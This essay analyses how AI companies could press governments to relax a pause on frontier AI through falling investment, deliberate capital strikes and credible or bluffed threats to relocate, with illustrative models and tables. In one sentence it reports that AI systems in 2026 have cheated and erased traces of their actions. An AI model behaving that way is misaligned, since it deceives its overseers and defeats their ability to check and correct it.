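# Structural power and relocation threats: how AI companies could press governments to relax a pause

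## What structural power is, and what an AI pause would restrict

Structural power is the influence that businesses have over a government because the government depends on their decisions about where to invest, what to produce and whom to employ. The idea comes from political science, and its best-known statement is Charles Lindblom's book *Politics and Markets* (1977). Some lawmakers and researchers want governments to impose an AI pause, which is a binding halt or limit, for a fixed or open period, on developing more capable frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and the work of building their successors. A government that imposed a pause would still depend on AI companies for investment, jobs, tax revenue and a technology that it may regard as a strategic asset. That dependence gives the companies a way to press the government to relax the pause,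 and some of the pressure arises without anyone at the companies intending it.

### Lindblom's argument

Lindblom began by observing that in a market economy, private firms decide where to build factories, which technologies to use, how to organise work and how much to invest. Consumers constrain these choices only loosely, because they can refuse to buy a product but have no say in where the firm builds its next plant.

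*Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on Hans Blokland's website, traces the rest of the argument through the book. A government cannot be indifferent to jobs, prices and growth, because a depression or high unemployment can bring it down. It cannot order firms to supply these things, so it has to induce them with tax breaks, subsidies, infrastructure, help for exports and a general readiness to give way. Officials who understand their position do this even without much admiration for businessmen. Such an official, Lindblom wrote, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so." He called the result the privileged position of business, meaning that business differs from ordinary interest groups because officials treat its leaders as people who perform a public function and might stop performing it.

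Lindblom thought that firms get a great deal from government, though not everything, and that recession or stagnation follows when they get too little. He also believed in 1977 that business had been losing privileges to government, very slowly, for decades. The privileged position of business is therefore a matter of degree. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, says that firms that can easily relocate have more of this power than firms that cannot. Whether investment responds to policy as the argument requires is an empirical question, with its own models and tests.

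Governments constantly forbid, tax, fine and close firms, but they ordinarily cannot order a private firm to invest. A pause falls within their powers because it forbids training runs, the long computations that produce models. But a government has no comparable way to make a company keep hiring, keep building data centres, or spend what a forbidden run would have cost on safety research. Once the pause is in place, most of what the government wants from the company will be the sort of thing Lindblom said governments must coax firms to do.

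Lindblom's list of what governments need is economic. AI adds strategic advantage, and officials already talk about that much as he would predict. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, about the race with China, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that regulation could let China win, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). These remarks fit Lindblom's account but are weak evidence for it, because politicians who simply dislike regulation, or whom lobbyists had persuaded, would say the same.

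### Structural and instrumental power

Political scientists contrast structural power with instrumental power, which is influence gained by deliberate political action such as lobbying, donations, advertising and hiring former officials. Lindblom treated the two separately and thought business was unusually strong in both.

Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a poor and thinly populated German state, is a clear example of structural power. The Blokland essay puts the investment at about five billion euros and the first workforce at 12,000, in a state whose yearly output was about 74 billion euros. Other German states wanted the factory too. Brandenburg's ministers took on the work of changing zoning plans, clearing forest, moving a railway station and winning over residents who objected. The jobs were enough to motivate them, without anyone paying them. This power had limits. At the start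 of 2022, months after production should have begun, Tesla still lacked its final building permit because environmental tests and appeals had to be completed first.

One example of instrumental power is Mobil Oil's response to Lindblom's own book. According to a 1978 review in *The New York Review of Books*, the company's officers thought his arguments important enough to pay for an advertisement in *The New York Times* attacking them. The advertisement was an attempt to persuade, and it could succeed or fail whether or not anyone depended on Mobil's oil.

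A legislature can weaken instrumental power by capping donations or making lobbyists register. As Good Authority points out, such rules don't affect structural power, which comes from firms' freedom to invest where they like. Threats have features of both kinds of power. When a chief executive warns a minister that a law will drive the company abroad, the warning is a deliberate political act, but its force depends on how much the government would lose if the company left and on whether the company would really go.

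### Three routes from dependence to pressure

Before a Swedish election, the industrialist Jacob Wallenberg told the *Financial Times* that left-wing policies carried a risk of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". Good Authority cites the remark as an example of structural power in use. The remark covers several different events that are worth distinguishing when considering an AI pause.

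Investment can fall without companies threatening the government or wanting anything from it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and its owner expects it to earn $12 billion, of which $5 billion depends on future models that a pause would forbid. Under the pause, expected earnings drop to $7 billion, so the owner cancels the project. If many companies cancel projects for the same reason in the same month, construction workers lose jobs and ministers come under pressure.

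A company can also withhold investment on purpose to make the government reconsider. This is usually called a capital strike, although writers also use the term for a shared reaction to policy that no one organised. Suppose the pause cuts the expected earnings only to $11 billion, so the data centre would still be profitable, but the owner cancels it to put pressure on the government. The owner gives up $1 billion in profit, which is a reason to doubt that the refusal would last. The government cannot tell the two cancellations apart from outside, because it cannot see the owner's forecasts. It should respond to them differently, because a concession might quickly end a deliberate refusal, whereas investment that fell because the project became unprofitable will return only when the project is profitable again.

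The company can also build the data centre in another country. An exit threat is a statement or signal that it will do so unless policy changes. If the company invests less or keeps its money in the bank, the economy suffers, but the restricted work still does not happen. If the work moves abroad, the government loses the investment and the work happens anyway. Restricted activity that reappears where the restriction does not apply is called leakage. It lets companies argue that the rule will fail at its own purpose, an argument that car makers and banks seldom have.

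### What a pause would stop, and what it would leave legal

How much pressure companies can exert through any of these routes depends on what the pause forbids. A company has little to lose by relocating if the pause bars almost everything it does, but more if it can still earn revenue at home by selling its existing models.

The bluntest form of pause is a halt on large training runs. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill to do this, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip from 2023, would reach that threshold in under twelve days, so any developer with a large data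 centre can cross it. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause would have no fixed length and officials would partly control when it ended, companies would have a reason to press for an early end.

On its own, a halt of this kind would still let companies train smaller models, run and sell existing ones, build data centres and design chips. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he hoped for medical breakthroughs. But the bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar define in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to include systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Roll Call adds that it would ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans. According to Geo News,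 AI systems in 2026 have already cheated and erased traces of their actions, so the ban could restrict much more than new training runs.

A waiting period is much milder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one on 30 November 2026 in an outline for federal law. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Lifland (2026) quotes the clause in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It restricts only this use of the new model, so the rule would still let the company train and sell it. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI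 by only 126 days* that research on the next model could also continue with the best model already in use.

That last allowance explains why the estimated delays are short. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The two estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also considers the figures highly uncertain. Still, a company has far less reason to relocate over a delay of a few months than over a halt with no end date.

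Amodei's outline would also let the government block a commercial release, or training and use inside a company, where the risk to the public was unacceptable. Projects would stay legal until the agency objected. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing such risks is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Deciding case by case also gives companies a new opportunity to use their structural power with each decision, whereas a fixed cap gives them one rule to fight over.

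Any of these rules could be national or international. A national pause leaves the same work legal elsewhere, except where the country's laws also apply to its companies or technology abroad. An international pause applies in every country that joins, so how much it helps against relocation depends on whether those countries include the ones able to host frontier AI. Sanders and Casar would start with a domestic pause and make it American policy to seek agreements abroad, backed by export controls, the laws that restrict transfers of goods and know-how. Lifland also favours pausing first, as soon as possible and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless, Lifland would resume development slowly. Casar said that some in the tech industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international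 agreement, which is the simplest version of the leakage argument.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States had no binding pause at the start of December 2026, and neither the American reporting nor the commentary on the proposals mentions one in force anywhere else. Congress had done little to restrain the industry by late September, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), and the Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds among Republicans. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies instead signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."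 The November elections may change the prospects in Congress. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and sees calls for restrictions building, though Trump could still veto a bill.

Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the call, though AI companies disagree on how far to go. He does not call his plan a pause, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A legally required wait would still limit the development of more capable models, so it would be a mild pause in the sense defined above.

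The halts so far have been voluntary. OpenAI paused training in 2026, according to a post by two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, summarised in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026).

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that safety and security teams may use a new model during those two weeks.

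Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. That is probably a slight underestimate. Both may be right, since Amodei is describing the setback to one competitor and Lifland the effect on the technology. Neither figure is much evidence of how a company would behave if forced to pause, because Anthropic set its own delay and can end it when it chooses, without first having to sway a government.

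## Investment that falls or is withheld at home

A company under a binding pause cannot restart a forbidden training run, but it still decides how much to spend on everything that remains legal. If that spending drops, the government may come under pressure to relax the pause even before any company asks.

### From lower profits to political pressure

Lindblom returned to his theme in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises its argument that many market reforms automatically bring a punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly's example is a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Employers cut jobs that are no longer profitable, and some capital leaves the country, without any need for employers to organise resistance. Parties foresee this and keep such proposals out of their programmes.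 Lindblom called the market a prison because it represses change, though he didn't think it stopped change completely.

If an AI pause followed the same route, companies would expect less profit from new data centres, chips and staff, so they would invest less. Jobs and tax revenue would fall, voters would blame the government, and officials would relax the pause to bring the investment back.

The political sociologist Fred Block explained why officials care so much about the middle of this chain in his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which is online at Jacobin. Governments fund themselves by taxing and borrowing, and both become harder when the economy shrinks. Like Lindblom, Block thought that high unemployment could bring a government down. He also thought that a government which survived it would have less authority to do anything else. These pressures apply whatever officials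 believe, so investors have a kind of veto over policy even though none of them sets out to use it.

The veto works through what Block called business confidence. A firm deciding whether to invest looks at wages and the size of its market, but also at the general climate, including whether taxes will rise, agencies will interfere and the economy will grow. Business confidence is the sum of firms' judgments about this climate across the country. Block stressed that it is crude, because each firm considers its own profits and nobody asks whether a policy serves business in the long run. Investors who expected a pause to lower returns over the next three years would therefore cut their spending, even though a pause might well be good for AI companies over twenty years, for instance by preventing an accident that would turn the public against them.

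Block illustrated the full sequence with a left-wing government that wins an election and attempts major reforms, a scenario he drew partly from Chile under Salvador Allende. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. If the government persists, prices rise, capital flees and a monetary crisis follows. The government then imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which frighten domestic firms into cutting investment. Unemployment and shortages spread until the government gives up its programme or falls. Block accepted that some businessmen conspire against such governments, but thought the sequence would unfold even if no one in business acted politically.

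An AI pause probably wouldn't set off that whole sequence. Block's crisis starts with reforms that shift income from profits to wages, and firms respond by raising prices. A pause shifts no income to workers, so currency speculators would have less to fear from it. His last stage, in which firms that distrust the rules invest less and people lose their jobs, applies better to a pause. The distrust could also spread beyond AI if investors in biotechnology or robotics concluded that those fields might be paused next.

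Block thought the veto fails in major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a major war, the government controls flows of capital, military production keeps people employed, and a firm that disrupted the economy would look unpatriotic. In a depression, investment is already so low that the threat of a further fall loses its force, while voters demand action. A government that paused AI after a disaster might benefit from a public mood like that of wartime, but it would not automatically have the military orders that replace private investment in a war. Block also expected the veto to return as conditions improved, so a pause that began in an emergency could come under more pressure as the emergency faded.

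### Before and after a policy takes effect

Block's argument implies that policies that hurt owners will usually depress investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) modeled this claim formally in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They found that once a suitable set of taxes and transfers is in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment, so the dependence thesis is false in this static sense. But they also found that a policy that does not reduce investment once in place can still reduce it before the government introduces the policy, if firms expect it.

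Both results can hold if, for example, a government taxes the profits that owners spend on themselves but exempts the profits they reinvest. Let t be the tax rate and R the amount that a dollar invested today will return next year. If the tax applies in both years, an owner who invests a dollar gives up 1 − t of spending today and gains (1 − t)R next year. The gain divided by the sacrifice is R, the same as without the tax, so the tax makes the owner poorer without changing the reward for investing.

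Now suppose the tax will start next year. The owner gives up a whole dollar of spending today and still gets back only (1 − t)R. With R at 1.10 and t at 20%, that is 88 cents, so it makes sense to spend the dollar now. After the tax starts, the reward goes back to 1.10 and investment recovers.

The static result is less reassuring about a ban than about a tax, because a legislature can design a tax that takes money from owners without reducing the reward for each further dollar of investment. A ban on large training runs removes the reward for every project that depended on those runs, for as long as the ban lasts. So there is no reason to expect investment in AI to recover just because investors have got used to the pause.

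A weaker version of the result still holds. Officials need enough total investment and employment, but it need not come from AI. They could offer tax credits for factories or order new power lines, and some of the engineers and electricians who would have built data centres would find other work. These measures cost money, and Lindblom would have seen them as further inducements to business. But they suggest that a government can reduce its dependence on one industry without giving that industry what it wants.

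The result about expectations applies more directly to a pause. Before a pause takes effect, a company has a reason to cancel data centres that would pay for themselves only with future models. But it also has a reason to finish training runs before they become illegal. A long debate in Congress could therefore reduce construction and speed up AI development at the same time, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of a pause want. The immediate halt in the Sanders–Casar bill would leave no gap between enactment and enforcement, though companies could still rush while Congress debated it.

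How long investors expect a pause to last matters just as much. If they think the government will give way within six months, they have good reason to keep building data centres for the models that will come after the pause, and the government feels little pressure. If they think the pause will last for years, they cancel projects now. A pause that investors expect to last therefore causes a larger fall in investment, most of it early.

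### How much governments have given way

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested the dependence thesis on 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in companies' tax burden. These cuts were larger during economic crises, when low investment was also associated with cuts in personal income tax. But the response was fairly small, and Swank concluded that governments have choices. Some may have combined tax relief for business with policies for their core supporters.

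Evidence from the United States is weaker still. *Bringing Power Back In* (Paster 2015), a review of research on business power, describes a 1991 study in which Quinn and Shapiro tested what drives changes in American corporate tax rates. They found that business spending on elections, a form of instrumental power, correlated with tax cuts, while the variables meant to capture structural power, such as declines in investment, did not.

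Both tests could miss many cases in which governments retreat. If a finance minister drops a planned tax rise for fear that it would reduce investment, the statistics will include neither a tax rise nor a fall in investment. Lindblom's "The Market as Prison" is about this kind of case. The tests could also wrongly count a tax cut as a retreat, because governments often cut taxes in a slump simply to revive the economy.

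A pause, like a tax, can be adjusted in small steps. A legislature could raise the threshold for forbidden training runs from 10^25 operations to 10^26, exempt medical models, or shorten a waiting period. If the small effects that Swank found are a guide, concessions like these are more likely than outright repeal.

The political scientist David Vogel objected that business power varies too much over time to be a fixed feature of capitalism. He criticised Lindblom and Robert Dahl in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987). In an earlier article, *The Power of Business in America* (1983), he noted that between 1965 and 1970 the United States enacted as many federal consumer protection laws as in the previous 75 years, and that business initiated only a handful of them. Vogel thought that business influence probably reached its lowest point in the recession of 1974–75, soon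 after the Arab oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. He acknowledged the electoral side of the argument, citing Edward Tufte's research on how the economy affects incumbents' chances of re-election. Culpepper agrees in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that earlier research struggled to explain why business so often lost.

The state of the economy seems to matter, but the evidence is mixed. Paster reports that Vogel's later work found that politicians listen to business more when the public thinks the economy is weak. Swank's finding of larger effects during crises fits this, but the recession of 1974–75 and Block's claim about depressions do not. Perhaps officials worry more about investment as the economy weakens, until it is so weak that they have little left to lose, and perhaps a scandal or a shortage can override that worry. If so, a government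 that introduced a pause during a boom could resist business pressure more easily at first, but less easily if the pause itself helped end the boom.

Two attempts to tax mining in Australia suggest that beliefs about investment can matter more than investment itself. Paster takes the comparison from work by Bell and Hindmoor. In 1987 the government adopted a new mining tax despite massive resistance from the industry, and the tax had no appreciable effect on investment. A later government proposed a similar tax, and its ministers did not believe that it would endanger investment either. But the industry ran a media campaign that persuaded the public the tax would lead to job losses, and the government dropped the plan for electoral reasons. The campaign was an exercise of instrumental power, but it worked because voters believed that mining companies had structural power and would respond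 to the tax by cutting jobs.

AI companies could make similar predictions about cancelled data centres. Outsiders would find these hard to check, because a company knows which of its sites depend on future models and officials mostly have to take its word. Paster describes research by Bernhagen on environmental and banking rules in Britain and Germany, which found that business groups gained influence from this kind of private information about what a policy would cost.

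### Withholding investment on purpose

In a deliberate capital strike, companies hold back even profitable projects to get something in return. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* lists the usual forms as layoffs, moving jobs or money abroad, refusing loans, or credibly threatening to do these things, along with a promise to relent once the government gives them what they want. One of its examples is the chief executive of a technology company who said that $181 billion held in an overseas tax haven would not come back "until there's a fair rate".

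In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) looked for this behaviour in the Obama administration's policymaking. They argue that researchers have overemphasised donations and lobbying. They write that companies sometimes combined disinvestment with demands for policy changes, and that these capital strikes could shape appointments, legislation and how agencies carried out the law. At other times, a threat, a hint that business confidence might drop, or talk about job creation was enough.

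This seems to contradict Quinn and Shapiro, who found that election money mattered and falling investment did not. But the two studies measured different things. A regression on tax rates would miss an investment strike that changed who ran an agency. A case study of one administration is more likely to detect such a strike, but it is a poor guide to how often companies try this and fail.

A company that strikes by refusing to build a profitable data centre gives up the profit and may also lose customers to a rival that goes ahead. Frontier AI has few developers, so they could coordinate more easily than thousands of small firms could. But they compete closely, and each would want to leave the striking to the others, because any that stopped building during a pause would have fewer chips than its rivals when the pause ended.

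Companies can sometimes get the benefits of a strike without organising one. In *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, Woll (2016) compares how four European governments rescued their banks after the 2008 crash. All four believed they couldn't let the banking system collapse, so the open question was who would pay. Woll likens the negotiations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The governments wanted the banks to act together and share the cost, and taxpayers paid more where the banks failed to do so.

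| Country | What the banks did | Effect on the public budget, as of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| France | All the major banks joined a common rescue plan | Gain of €2.4 billion (0.1% of GDP) |
| Denmark | The industry ran a shared rescue fund with public backing | Gain of €0.72 billion (0.3% of GDP) |
| Germany | Talks on a joint plan broke down | Cost of €16.56 billion (0.7% of GDP) |
| Ireland | Banks dealt with the government singly or in pairs | Cost of €35.72 billion (22.3% of GDP) |

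French banking consisted mainly of a handful of large Paris-based banks whose leaders talked to one another and to regulators every day. German banks belonged to three separate groups with different business models and little solidarity. The German banks' fragile agreement collapsed shortly after Joseph Ackermann of Deutsche Bank, who had taken part in the talks, said that he would be ashamed to take public money.

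Woll concludes that structural power is strongest when an industry takes no collective action, but four cases are too few to establish this firmly. Ireland's bailout cost so much partly because banks deceived the government and officials misjudged the problem, as Woll also reports. Time pressure also helped the banks, because credit to the rest of the economy could dry up within days.

AI companies under a pause would have no such deadline. If they did nothing, the government could wait, and the restricted work would stay stopped. Their inaction would matter if the government needed them to act together, for example by keeping safety researchers employed during the pause or paying into a fund for places that had lost data centres. Each company could reasonably say that the others should go first. But there are only a few leading AI companies, so a government would have a better chance of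 getting a joint agreement than Germany had with its banks.

### Telling a strike from caution

A project cancelled to put pressure on a government looks the same from outside as one cancelled because demand has fallen, but the government can look for clues. It could check whether data-centre owners with no frontier models of their own are cancelling too, which would make falling demand the more likely cause. It could also compare what executives tell ministers with what they tell shareholders. If a company tells ministers that a site is unviable but tells shareholders that it is only delayed, the cancellation may be meant as pressure.

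The concession a company would accept reveals even more about why it stopped building. A company that stopped to put pressure on the government might resume in exchange for an unrelated tax cut or the removal of a regulator it dislikes, neither of which would revive a site that had become unprofitable.

The timing of a cancellation is poor evidence of whether a company is trying to pressure the government. Cancelling a project just before a vote in Congress could be an attempt to influence the vote, but a cautious company would also hold off until then because the result decides whether its project will be profitable. In many cases executives may not separate the two motives, since they are worried about returns and also happy for the government to know it.

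The government also has some leverage. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, describes structural power as mutual dependence. The largest banks in the United States make most of their money there, so they need the tolerance of American authorities as much as those authorities need them. An AI company that kept selling its existing models at home during a pause would be in a similar position. It would have to weigh what it might gain by withholding investment against the risk of angering the government that regulates its main market.

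### How large the loss could be

A pause is meant to stop some investment. If a company can't train a larger model, it won't pay for the electricity and engineers that the training run would have used, and the government accepted that loss when it passed the law. Voters who lose their jobs may not care that this part of the loss was intended, but a minister can at least defend it on those grounds.

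The pressure to relax the pause comes mostly from investments that would still be legal but no longer profitable. A company might have planned a data centre to run models two generations ahead of today's, and a utility a gas plant to power it. A halt on training runs would forbid neither project. Data centres that serve today's customers are less at risk, because people would keep using existing models. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would leave most planned projects intact, but a halt with no end date could undo many of them.

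Multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate of the direct loss as a share of GDP: AI investment as a share of GDP, the fraction of that investment that goes to domestic producers, and the fraction that companies cancel. The domestic fraction matters because GDP counts only what a country produces. When a company cancels an order for imported chips, the production is lost in the country that would have made them.

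Suppose that AI investment is 2% of GDP, half of it goes to domestic producers, and companies cancel 60% of it. The direct loss is 2% × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.6% of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States', that is $180 billion. If the government would have collected a quarter of that in taxes, it also loses $45 billion in revenue. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the loss changes in proportion to each.

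| Assumed case | AI investment (% of GDP) | Domestic share | Share cancelled | Direct loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Halt with no end date | 2 | 50% | 60% | 0.6 |
| The same halt during a bigger AI boom | 3 | 50% | 60% | 0.9 |
| The same boom, with most sites for existing models cancelled too | 3 | 50% | 90% | 1.35 |

The difference between the first two rows is large enough to matter politically. A loss of 0.1% of GDP would be hard to find in the national statistics, but a loss of 0.6% would be visible. On its own, the larger loss would slow an economy growing by 2% a year but not push it into recession.

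A pause would lower the growth rate by more than it lowers the level of GDP, because it would also end an expansion. Suppose that AI investment had risen from 1.5% to 2% of GDP in the year before the pause, again with half of it domestic, adding about 0.25 percentage points to growth. If total growth was 2%, the rest of the economy contributed 1.75 points. In the year of the pause, AI investment would subtract 0.6 points instead of adding 0.25, and growth would fall to about 1.15%.

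In the following year, AI investment stays at its new low level and subtracts nothing more from growth. If the rest of the economy has held up, growth returns to 1.75% and the headlines improve, even though the government has conceded nothing and the data centres remain cancelled. A government that can last the first year or so is therefore in a much better position than one that faces an election during it.

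Falling share prices could add a loss of similar size. Suppose households own shares worth one and a half times GDP, a third of that value is in companies whose share prices depend heavily on AI, and a pause cuts those prices by 30%. Households lose wealth equal to 15% of GDP. If they spend three cents less a year for each dollar lost, consumption falls by 0.45% of GDP. Domestic output falls by slightly less, because some of that spending would have gone on imports. Unlike a cancelled building project, a fall in share prices could come on the day a pause started to look likely, and the people who lost money would know at once.

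Several things could make the total worse. Construction workers who lose their jobs spend less in local shops. Lenders who financed data centres may not get their money back, and may then lend less to everyone. If AI was about to make other industries more productive, a pause would delay those gains, and over several years the loss from that delay could exceed everything in the table.

Other effects would soften the fall in investment. The central bank could cut interest rates, which would help housebuilders and manufacturers. Electricity and skilled labour would become cheaper for firms that had been competing with data centres for them. Companies would also finish many half-built projects, so the fall would spread over more than one year. The sums also leave out any value for the harm that a pause is supposed to prevent.

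A national figure also does not show where the losses fall. A county that has approved a $10 billion data centre and planned its school budget around the property tax could lose far more than 0.6% of its income. Its representatives would have a reason to ask for an exemption well before the national growth figures came out.

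## When a threat to leave is credible

An AI company that dislikes a pause can threaten to move the restricted work to another country. It can easily make this threat without meaning it, so the government has to judge whether the company would really leave. The threat is credible if the company would do better by leaving than by staying after the government refused its demands. That depends on the company's outside option (what it gets if bargaining fails), which here is its value after moving abroad.

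### The company's choice

A small model shows what the company has to weigh. The amounts, in billions of dollars, are illustrative and not estimates of what a real move would cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| H | The company's value if it stays at home under the pause | 60 |
| A | Its value abroad if the destination stays out of the pause | 100 |
| A′ | Its value abroad if the destination joins the pause | 50 |
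| r | The probability that the destination joins | varies |
| C | The cost of moving | 25 |
| q | The probability that the home government blocks the move | varies |
| B | The company's loss, on top of C, if the government blocks the move | 40 |

The company leaves only if

(1 − q)[(1 − r)A + rA′] − qB − C > H

The square brackets contain the company's average value abroad, allowing for the chance that the destination joins the pause. The company gets this value only if the move succeeds, which has probability 1 − q. If the government blocks the move, the company loses B. It pays C either way.

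If the government can't block the move and the destination will never join the pause, leaving is worth 100 − 25 = 75. This is more than the 60 from staying, so the threat is credible. If the destination has a 40% chance of joining, the average value abroad falls to 80 and leaving is worth only 55, so the threat is not credible. If the destination will never join but the home government has a 30% chance of blocking the move, leaving is worth 70 − 12 − 25 = 33, which is also less than staying.

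| Chance that the destination joins (r) | Chance that the government blocks the move (q) | Value of leaving | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75 | Yes |
| 40% | 0 | 55 | No |
| 0 | 30% | 33 | No |
| 20% | 0 | 65 | Yes |
| 0 | 5% | 68 | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | 58.5 | No |

The last three rows show that two small risks can together stop a threat to leave from being credible, even when neither would do so alone. With these numbers, the company stays if the destination has more than a 30% chance of joining the pause, or if the home government has more than about an 11% chance of blocking the move. So a government can make the threat not credible without being able to stop every departure.

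The model makes failed moves costly by assuming that a company has no home business to return to if the government blocks its move. If the company could instead resume its old position, worth 60, after losing B and the cost of the attempt, the government would need about a 19% chance of blocking the move to deter it, rather than 11%. The risk of being blocked deters a company only if failed attempts are expensive. If they cost nothing, the company might as well try, since at worst it would end up where it started.

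The company can also wait until the destination has decided whether to join, and then move only if it has declined. If there is a 20% chance that the destination will join, leaving now is worth 65, which is better than staying. Waiting gives the company an 80% chance of 75 and a 20% chance of 60, or 72 on average, minus any loss from the delay. A company with a credible threat might therefore stay while governments negotiate, and its staying would not prove that it had been bluffing.

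### When the government gives way

A government might let the company go even if the threat is credible. It has reason to give way only if the loss it would suffer from the company leaving, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the company leaving if refused, is greater than what it would lose by relaxing the pause.

Leakage makes D larger. Suppose the government values the pause's safety benefits at 30 and would lose all of them by relaxing it. If the company left, the government would lose jobs, taxes and strategic advantage worth 35. It would also lose half the safety benefits, because some of the dangerous work would continue abroad. D is then 35 + 15 = 50, and the government relaxes the pause only if it thinks departure is more than 60% likely. If the departure would eliminate all the safety benefits, D rises to 65 and the required probability drops to 46%, so companies have a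 reason to play up leakage.

A concession also has to be large enough to keep the company from leaving. In the first row of the table, leaving is worth 75 to the company, so a concession that raises the value of staying from 60 to 70 would weaken the pause and still lose the company. The company also has to believe that the concession will last. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government will later restore the full pause, a concession that would otherwise make staying worth 75 makes it worth only 67.5.

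The government could instead pay the company 15 to stay and keep the pause intact. That is less than the 30 in safety benefits it would otherwise give up, but rivals would probably ask for the same payment. An exemption has the same problem, because a company that falls behind an exempt competitor has a strong case for its own.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, find similar conditions in a more general model. A government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, object or put up with it. When both sides know the facts, the government reverses course only if the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss and the government values the citizen's continued support more than what it took. They argue, against a common view, that being able to leave is not enough to give someone power. A citizen with a very good alternative may also leave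 without objecting first, which gives the government no chance to reverse course.

Their model also implies that open threats are a poor guide to which companies have power. A government that needs a company and knows it can leave will avoid imposing the policy, so the strongest companies may never have to threaten anything. By the time a legislature passes a pause, it has probably decided that the companies will stay or that it can bear to lose them. Threats after that point will come mostly from companies that the government already expects to stay or is willing to lose, though it may have misjudged them.

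Silence is no more reliable than a threat as a guide to what a company will do. Clark and colleagues point out that most East Germans seemed loyal until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989 and gave them a way out. They then protested in large numbers, and the government gave in. AI companies that accepted a pause quietly because they had nowhere to go could likewise become much more demanding if a country with plenty of electricity and chips offered to take them.

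### Bluffing

So far we have assumed that the government knows what the company would gain by leaving. In practice it may not know C, because the company knows more about its own contracts, its staff and how hard its systems are to move. It may not know A either, for example if another country has privately offered the company cheap power or a subsidy.

Suppose moving costs a company either 25 or 50. If the cost is 25, leaving is worth 75 and the threat is real. If it is 50, leaving is worth only 50 and the company would stay. Either way, the company has a reason to say it will leave. If the government thinks there is a 70% chance that the cost is low, its expected loss from refusing is 0.7 × 50 = 35. That exceeds the 30 it would lose by relaxing the pause, so it gives in, even though the company may be bluffing. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, its expected loss is 25 and it refuses.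 It then loses any company whose threat was real, though it would have preferred to relax the pause to keep that company.

In the 70% case, a government that could tell the two kinds of company apart would give way only to the one that would really leave. Its average loss would fall from 30 to 21, so the information would be worth up to 9 to it. Amodei's outline for federal law would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have, but they would check safety practices, not relocation plans.

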